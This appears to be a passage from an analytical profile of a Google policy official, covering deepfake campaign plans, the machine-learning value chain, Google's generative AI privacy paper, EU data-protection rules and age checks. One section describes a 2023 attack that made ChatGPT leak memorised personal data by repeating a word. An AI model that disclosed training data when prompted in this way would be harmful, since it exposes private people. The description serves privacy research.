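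Charlet did not propose a verification system. The joint statement she proposed would have taken little effort, but it would mostly have repeated what the treaty already required, and Russia would have been one of its five lead signatories. In her defence, the treaty has a decent record despite its weakness. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the Geneva meetings, points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared.

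AI could also weaken her argument by helping people with the practical steps that CRISPR left difficult. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant, and such small numbers leave a lot of uncertainty. The AI users did tend to get further through the intermediate steps.

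The gap was much larger on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast supports Charlet's view that knowledge was only one of the obstacles. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. Its results also apply more to amateurs than to governments, which can hire trained biologists and give them AI.

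### A deepfake plan for political campaigns

In 2019 Charlet turned to AI itself. That September she and Danielle Citron, a law professor then at Boston University, published *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes* (Charlet and Citron 2019), a plan for US presidential campaigns. They defined deepfakes as fully synthesized audio or video of someone saying or doing something they did not, and called it "only a matter of time" before manipulated or fabricated material about a major candidate surfaced in the 2020 race. They thought that within months it might be impossible to tell real videos from fake ones, and that a fake posted the night before the vote could tip an election.

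They advised every campaign to take eight steps in advance:

1. Pledge not to knowingly spread fake or manipulated media about opponents, and ask supporters to do the same.
2. Learn each social media platform's rules on such content and how to report it.
3. Choose a response team that includes the campaign manager, a lawyer, and communications and policy staff.
4. Get a briefing from experts on current threats.
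5. Run a "red team" exercise, in which staff work out how an attacker might use a fake against the candidate.
6. Build contacts at platforms, fact-checking organisations and large news outlets.
7. Arrange quick access to original recordings of the candidate.
8. Prepare web pages and templates for a rebuttal.

When a fake appeared, the campaign would first judge how harmful it was and how fast it was spreading. A fake clip of a candidate saying they prefer Coke to Pepsi would need no emergency response. For a serious fake, the campaign would publish the truth while platforms removed the clip or made it less visible. Afterwards, the campaign would contact groups of voters who still believed the falsehood.

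Most of this is ordinary crisis management, and it is cheap enough to be worth doing even if the threat is uncertain. The seventh step is limited because an original recording can expose an altered clip, but a fully synthetic clip has no original to compare it with. The plan also covers only fakes that pass as real, and politicians can falsely claim that real material is fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that AI had generated a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally.

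The forecast for 2020 was half right. Manipulated video of a major candidate circulated, and in March 2020 Twitter put its first "manipulated media" label on a misleadingly cut clip of Joe Biden that a White House aide had posted. But the clip was made with simple editing, like the altered video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that Charlet and Citron had called a "cheap fake". No deepfake had a visible effect on the result. Charlet and Citron had based part of their warning on a claim that people are ten times more likely to spread fake news than accurate stories. The best-known study, by MIT researchers in 2018, found that false stories on Twitter were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted.

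Later elections came closer to what they had described. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss how to rig the election. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls that imitated Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary, which he won anyway. Much of the plan concerns social media companies, so it would have been of limited help against robocalls.

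Few campaigns seem to have taken the advice. In 2025 more than a dozen members of Congress from both parties told reporters that they had no emergency plan for deepfakes, according to NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren't Prepared*. Representative Tim Burchett, whose office had already found fakes of him online, said he had no protocol and expected to "get popped on something". By then 26 states had laws on AI-generated media in campaigns, but most platforms had given content moderation lower priority, which weakens any plan that relies on them to remove fakes. Tim Harper, a policy analyst, told NOTUS that many factors would have to coincide for a single fake to change an election's outcome.

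### Who gains from machine learning

A month before the deepfake plan, Charlet was the last of six authors on *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics* (Stanton, Lung and colleagues, 2019). The group asked which countries would profit from machine learning, in which computers learn to make decisions from data without explicit instructions. They divided the work into five stages, each adding value to the one before, and used rough measures to see which countries led at each.

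| Stage | Work involved | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathering raw data from phones, sensors and other devices | China, with 1.22 billion mobile device users, and India, with 0.44 billion |
| Data storage | Keeping the data in large data centres | The United States, which hosted or owned 40 percent of the very largest centres |
| Data preparation | Cleaning and labelling the data | China and India in science and engineering graduates; the United States in workers on Amazon's online labour market |
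| Algorithm training | Configuring an algorithm to make predictions from the data | The United States in highly cited patents and chip sales; Taiwan in chip manufacturing |
| Application development | Turning predictions into products | Asia and the Pacific, Europe and North America, with about 30 percent each of mobile app developers |

China and the United States were "fast movers" that invested at nearly every stage, while "moderate movers" such as Germany, Japan and South Korea concentrated on a few. Most developing countries were "slow starters", but Stanton and her co-authors saw opportunities for them. Brazil had used cheap electricity to attract data centres, and labelling images required no English. They expected inequality to grow between and within countries if the slow starters received no help.

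Some of the measures are weak, and the six themselves called them imperfect. The number of app developers, for instance, is a poor guide to who can build a product that uses machine learning. Hope for data labelling soon faded even within the group. Two months later, in *The World Isn’t Ready for AI to Upend the Global Economy*, Weber and Stanton (2019) described labelling as "extremely low-value-add work" from which workers learn little that would lead to better jobs. This is a serious problem for the earlier paper, which had presented labelling as one of the two most immediate opportunities for poor countries.

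The United States and China still lead in AI. Defense One (2026) reported that US intelligence now calls China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in the field. The relative importance of the stages has changed much more. In 2019 a company would typically train an algorithm for one task, often on data that people had labelled. Since then a few companies have built very large general models, trained at first mostly on unlabelled text, and many others build their products on them. This has made the training stage far more important, so a country's number of phone users is a poor guide to its prospects. India came second in both phone users and graduates, but no Indian company has a model that rivals the best American and Chinese ones.

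Chips have become the main point of control over AI. The 2019 paper reported that US companies sold all the graphics processors used for training, while factories in Taiwan, South Korea and China made most of the hardware. Weber and Stanton noted that governments could restrict access to such specialised equipment. In October 2022, the United States limited sales of advanced AI chips to China.

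## Google's case on generative AI, privacy and regulation

General-purpose AI models created a privacy problem because developers train them on text from much of the public web, and some of that text is about people who never agreed to this use. In June 2024 Google published a working paper on privacy and generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code from patterns learned in training data. Charlet introduced the paper on 4 June in a signed post on the company's blog.

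Google's *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024) names no author and uses the company's "we" throughout, though CryptoSlate's *Google publishes new policy paper emphasizing privacy in AI development* called Charlet the paper's author. She may well have contributed substantially, since her team covers privacy policy, but her name appears only on the post, *Designing for privacy in an AI world* (Charlet 2024).

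### Why Google wants the rules on applications

Google divides generative AI into two phases. A developer first trains a model, and then the developer or another company builds products on it. The working paper recommends that privacy controls generally focus on the application level, the product a person uses. Leaks of personal data and invented claims about private people often happen at this level, and a company can add safeguards there. Charlet made the same case a little more firmly, calling application-level safeguards the most feasible approach and, "we believe, the most effective one".

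Google's argument starts from how language models are trained. A model processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that represent relationships in the data, until it is good at predicting the next word. After "rock and", for example, it should rate "roll" as more likely than "shoelace". Charlet wrote that models are not "databases". Training is not designed to identify anyone, and Google says only a very small fraction of the text is personal data, such as biographies on Wikipedia, job histories on professional sites and newspaper comment on living people.

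Google argues that this small fraction is useful. A model that writes about historical or current events has to get people's names right, and Charlet added that names from different cultures can help reduce bias. To show what would be lost, Google replaced every name in a sentence with a symbol and got "X went to X's house while X was visiting X". The example is a bit unfair, because a developer could swap private people's names for invented ones and the sentence would still make sense. Finding the names is harder, because a filter may not be able to tell whether a word is a name or whether the person is alive.

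Filters also remove good data by mistake. Google once considered filtering out a particular type of identifier, but found that it had the same format as the four X and Y coordinates that describe a two-dimensional box. Deleting everything in that format could have noticeably weakened the model's grasp of numbers and geometry. Google did not measure this effect or say how often such overlaps occur.

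The last reason is that removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model is an unsolved research problem. Engineers also struggle to identify which examples led to a given answer. Retraining the model without those examples is possible in theory but extremely expensive. Google launched a research competition on "machine unlearning" in 2023, and its current policy page, *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations*, lists a later paper by Google researchers and others under the title *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

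Google is right that personal data is hard to remove from a finished model, but this counts against the company's conclusion. If nobody can do it reliably, developers have more reason to be careful before training, when they can still remove the data.

### Minimizing data and filtering answers

Data minimization is the principle that an organisation should process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Google argues that this does not rule out very large training sets, and cites the French privacy regulator in support. The regulator added that developers should avoid using unnecessary personal data. That condition is hard to apply because a general-purpose model has such a broad purpose that almost any text is arguably relevant. The principle therefore restricts developers very little unless a regulator specifies which data they can do without.

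Google describes some data minimization before training. Developers can drop spam pages, remove identity documents and payment card details, and delete duplicate copies of the same text, which makes a model less likely to memorize it. But most of Google's examples concern products. By default, its chatbot Gemini deletes a user's activity after 18 months, which is a long time for a company arguing for application-level safeguards. Users can change the period to 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off.

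The working paper also sketches a filter to protect private people, which would work roughly as follows:

1. A user types a question, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) estimates whether it contains a person's name.
2. If it does, the classifier judges whether that person is a public or a private figure.
3. If the person seems to be private, the product can decline to answer.
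4. The product can also check whether the company has approved a request to remove a particular result, and try to suppress matching answers.

This classifier has much the same problem as the training filters that Google considers unreliable. It too must recognise names and infer whom they refer to, and many private people share a name with someone famous. The first step would also miss a question such as who lives at a certain address, because it contains no name. But errors do much less harm here, because a bad output filter spoils individual answers and the company can fix it quickly, while a bad training filter affects everything the model learns until the next training run.

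### The four recommendations

Google asked policymakers and the wider privacy community to do four things:

1. **Balance benefits and risks.** Apply existing privacy principles in proportion to both, test new products in regulatory "sandboxes" (supervised trials), and align rules across countries.
2. **Focus on the outputs.** Aim privacy standards at the products that businesses and consumers use.
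3. **Protect access to publicly available data.** Avoid using privacy law to restrict the processing of public data, and keep data moving across borders.
4. **Invest in "opportunity research".** Develop AI tools that improve privacy and security.

Google supports the third recommendation with a security argument. Criminal organisations and hostile intelligence services can train models on public data even if the law forbids it. Google warns that if the law stops companies from doing the same, "bad actors can develop more powerful models than rule-bound companies".

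This argument is the weakest part of the paper. Criminals rarely have the chips or the money to train a leading model, and mostly use models that others have built. Hostile states are a more serious concern, but their limited access to chips holds them back more than stricter privacy law for companies would help them. Google gave no estimate of how much a stricter rule would reduce models' capability, and a duty to remove home addresses would hardly give a hostile intelligence service a decisive advantage. The same argument could also be made against any other law that binds companies, because hostile intelligence services ignore those laws too.

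The call for AI-driven cyber defence is better, because preventing a breach protects everyone whose records are in the system. In the paper, Google suggests tools that detect threats faster, spot employees who have more network access than they need, and stop people from copying personal data out of the network. But a tool that looks for suspicious copying has to monitor employees, which reduces their privacy, and Google does not discuss this. Google also asks privacy specialists to help counter two attacks on AI itself. "Training extraction" means getting a model to reveal its training data, and "prompt injection" means hiding instructions in material that a model will read.

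### What models remember

Training data can be extracted from the model itself, which is a problem for the claim that the main risks lie in the application. In November 2023 a team that included Google DeepMind researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began to print passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. The team spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages word for word.

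OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave like a helpful assistant, which hid the memorised text without removing it. The leak happened through the product, as we would expect from Google's account, but the product could leak the details only because they were already in the model. Deleting duplicates from the training data is a training-level safeguard that takes fairly few resources and makes such leaks less likely. Google says in its current policy that this helps to prevent near-copies of training data and reduces the chance that personal data will appear in answers.

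An output filter also protects people only while it is running. Several companies, including Google, publish models that anyone can download, and a user who runs one on their own computer can leave the filter out. For those models, only the protections the developer put in place before and during training reliably last.

The two phases are not clearly separate either. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that developers train later versions of their models on people's chats, and also get training data from brokers and through licences. It adds that personal data inevitably ends up in training sets unless developers act. Google's working paper says the company may fine-tune Gemini (train it further) on users' conversations. A person who tells a chatbot about an illness may therefore be supplying training data while using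 an application.

In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. They wanted companies to ask permission first and to filter personal information out of chats by default. These limits would not apply to public web data, so most of Google's arguments about history, language and names are not objections to these limits.

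### What European regulators say about training

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to any processing of personal data, including training AI models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on how the law applies to these models (EDPB 2024). The board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, so regulators have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain the data by asking it questions, using any means reasonably likely to be tried. Under this test, the argument that a model is not a database does little to show that it is anonymous.

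The board accepted that a developer may train AI models on personal data under "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains. The developer must pass a three-step test by identifying a lawful interest, showing that the processing is necessary for it, and showing that people's rights and interests do not outweigh it. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* lists measures that can help a developer pass, such as replacing names with pseudonyms, offering an unconditional opt-out from the start, and not collecting certain categories of data from websites.

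If a developer breaks the law when training a model, the effect on later use depends on who uses the model and whether it contains personal data. If the developer itself uses a model that still contains such data, a regulator may find that use unlawful too. Another company that deploys the model should make an appropriate check on how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later operation. The board therefore gives developers a reason to remove personal data from their models, which a rule aimed only at applications would largely fail to do.

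EU governments have since moved towards Google's position, though not steadily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. One new article would have said expressly that developers can use legitimate interest for AI training. According to Agence Europe (2026), the EU's data protection authorities supported this in February 2026 provided it came with safeguards, but by April the member states opposed it. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* reported that the governments planned to move the idea to a recital, the explanatory part of a law. It called this the wrong signal because developers needed legal certainty.

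The member states then changed their minds and, on 21 October 2026, agreed on a position that puts the rule back into an article and covers both developing and operating AI, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The rule is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, summed up the October position as more AI training and less data protection. The campaign group noyb called it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Its founder, Max Schrems, had warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". His warning goes too far if regulators apply the three-step test seriously, since the test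 can still rule out some uses, but it is reasonable if they treat the new article as deciding the outcome in advance.

Even so, the EU text is less permissive than Google's 2024 request to "avoid the use of privacy law to restrict the processing of public data". A developer relying on legitimate interest still has to justify its training.

### Who gains, and how good the argument is

Google gains from the rule it proposes. It trains leading models mainly on public web data, so limits on that data would raise its costs and perhaps make the models worse. It already has the filters, deletion settings and lawyers that application-level rules require. Such rules would also shift some of the work from the few companies that train large models to the many smaller ones that build products on them.

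Google is nevertheless right that many practical harms occur when a product gives someone an answer, and that a company can correct a product much faster than a model. It is also right that a law requiring developers to remove every trace of personal data before training would be nearly impossible to obey and would make models worse at answering questions about public life.

But the case for concentrating on applications does not justify leaving training mostly alone. Application-level safeguards cannot help once someone gets around them or runs the model without them. They also do nothing for a person who objects to their data being used for training at all, such as someone who posted about a divorce on a small forum and never expected a company to build a product from it. European law covers the use of personal data in training, whereas Google treats privacy mainly as a question of what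 personal data a model reveals.

A sensible rule would require developers, before training, to take steps that are cheap and rarely remove good data. Google already describes several of them, including deleting duplicates and removing card numbers and identity documents. It also says it does not collect data from pages behind a login unless the site's owner allows it. A workable opt-out and a ban on using private chats without permission would go further than Google wants, but neither would stop a model from learning basic facts about historical figures such as Napoleon. Regulators could then put most of their remaining effort into products, as Charlet and Google suggest.

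### Agents and privacy-enhancing technologies

By 2026 Google was applying its views to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email, calendars and payment services. In its guidance on securing agents, Google names two main dangers, harmful or unintended actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and accepts that greater autonomy brings greater risk. Agents strengthen the 2024 argument in one respect, because what they can reveal about someone depends mostly on the inbox or health records they are allowed to open, and much less on the web pages in their training data.

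They also show the limits of checking outputs. A filter can block a sentence before a user sees it, but an agent may already have sent an email. Google seems to recognise this. Its Indian team wrote in *Building the safety foundations for India’s agentic future* (2026) that safety can no longer be "a final checkpoint before launch" and must be part of an agent's architecture from the first day.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, set out the company's privacy policy for agents in a March 2026 speech, *Evolving expectations of what’s possible* (Walker, 2026). He promised controls over what an agent can access, protections for sensitive subjects, and training "only on what is needed" to provide a good service and improve it over time. The last promise applies data minimization to training, although "improve it over time" leaves Google a lot of room to decide what is needed.

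Walker also wanted governments to reward the use of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation use data while revealing less about individuals. One is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise so that the result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Another is federated learning, in which people's devices train a shared model and send back updates while the raw data stays on the devices. Google's *Responsible Development And Use of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2025) asked governments to use such methods themselves, fund research and offer clear rules and incentives. The 2024 paper had suggested that regulators might reduce fines for companies that use them. That could encourage good practice, but a regulator should reduce a fine only if the technique protected the data at issue.

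These technologies also complicate Google's claim that protecting privacy during training reduces a model's quality. Terzis (2025) argued in *Google’s Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI* that privacy protections are "not inherently at odds with utility". In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google said it was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That would be a large loss of quality for a leading model today, but differential privacy limits what the model can memorise.

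The policies on agents and privacy-enhancing technologies are Google's, and Charlet signed none of these documents, though her 2024 post praised such technologies in general terms. Her listed talks include one on accountable AI in 2024 and one on technology in "a new era" in 2025. In *FPF Experts Take The Stage at the 2025 IAPP Global Privacy Summit*, Valentino (2025) reported that the 2025 panel, which also included the software industry's trade group and the defence contractor Palantir, favoured compatible rules and transparency about models, but did not quote Charlet.

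Charlet appears to have made no signed public statement on frontier AI risk, meaning the danger that the most advanced models could cause disasters or escape human control. Her colleagues have written on related subjects, but their views are poor evidence of hers. Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, presented Google's work on responsible AI, and Walker (2026), in *Resilience in the AI era*, argued for Google's position on cyber defence.

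### Age checks and parental controls

Charlet has been more specific in public about children. *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond* (Charlet 2025), a signed post of 13 June 2025, was about age assurance, which means establishing or estimating a user's age. She supported the European Commission's approach of matching the method to the risk, and promoted Credential Manager, a Google tool that lets a website request proof of age from a visitor's digital wallet. The tool uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can show that someone is over 18 without revealing their name, birthday or anything else.

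This is a strong example of data minimization because the site learns only the fact it needs. However, the proof shows only that the wallet's owner is an adult, and a child may have borrowed the phone. Charlet also acknowledged that using the proof for age bands below 18 would need further work on standards and protections.

In the same post she criticised a rival plan, backed by Meta, under which app stores would check ages for every app. She objected that it would miss desktop computers, might not work for apps preinstalled on phones, as Meta's often are, and would send users' age bands to millions of developers who don't need them. Google runs one of the two main app stores, so the plan would put much of the work on Google and relieve Meta of it. Her objection to sharing age data is still strong, since the developer of a calculator app has no reason to know that a user is 12. Her objection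 about coverage is weaker, because the tool she recommended was for Android devices.

Some of Google's own methods are less sparing with data. In July 2025, *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025) announced a limited US trial of technology that sorts users into over and under 18. The technology estimates age from account activity such as searches and YouTube viewing, so it analyses adults' behaviour as well as children's. Google also supports a complete ban on personalised advertising to anyone under 18.

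In January 2026 Charlet defended a change to Family Link, Google's parental controls. Children had been able to end supervision themselves at 13, and Constantinescu (2026), in *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash*, reported that parents had discovered Google was emailing children before that birthday to tell them they could. After public criticism, the company began to require a parent's approval. Charlet wrote on LinkedIn that teenagers would now keep the protections until they and their parents both "feel ready for the next step", according to Creative Collaboration's *Google changes key parental control setting in wake of high-profile criticism* (2026). Google now applies the rule to everyone under 18, which gives parents a veto that a 17-year-old may have good reasons to resent, for instance if the parent is controlling or abusive. Charlet's statement did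 not address that case.
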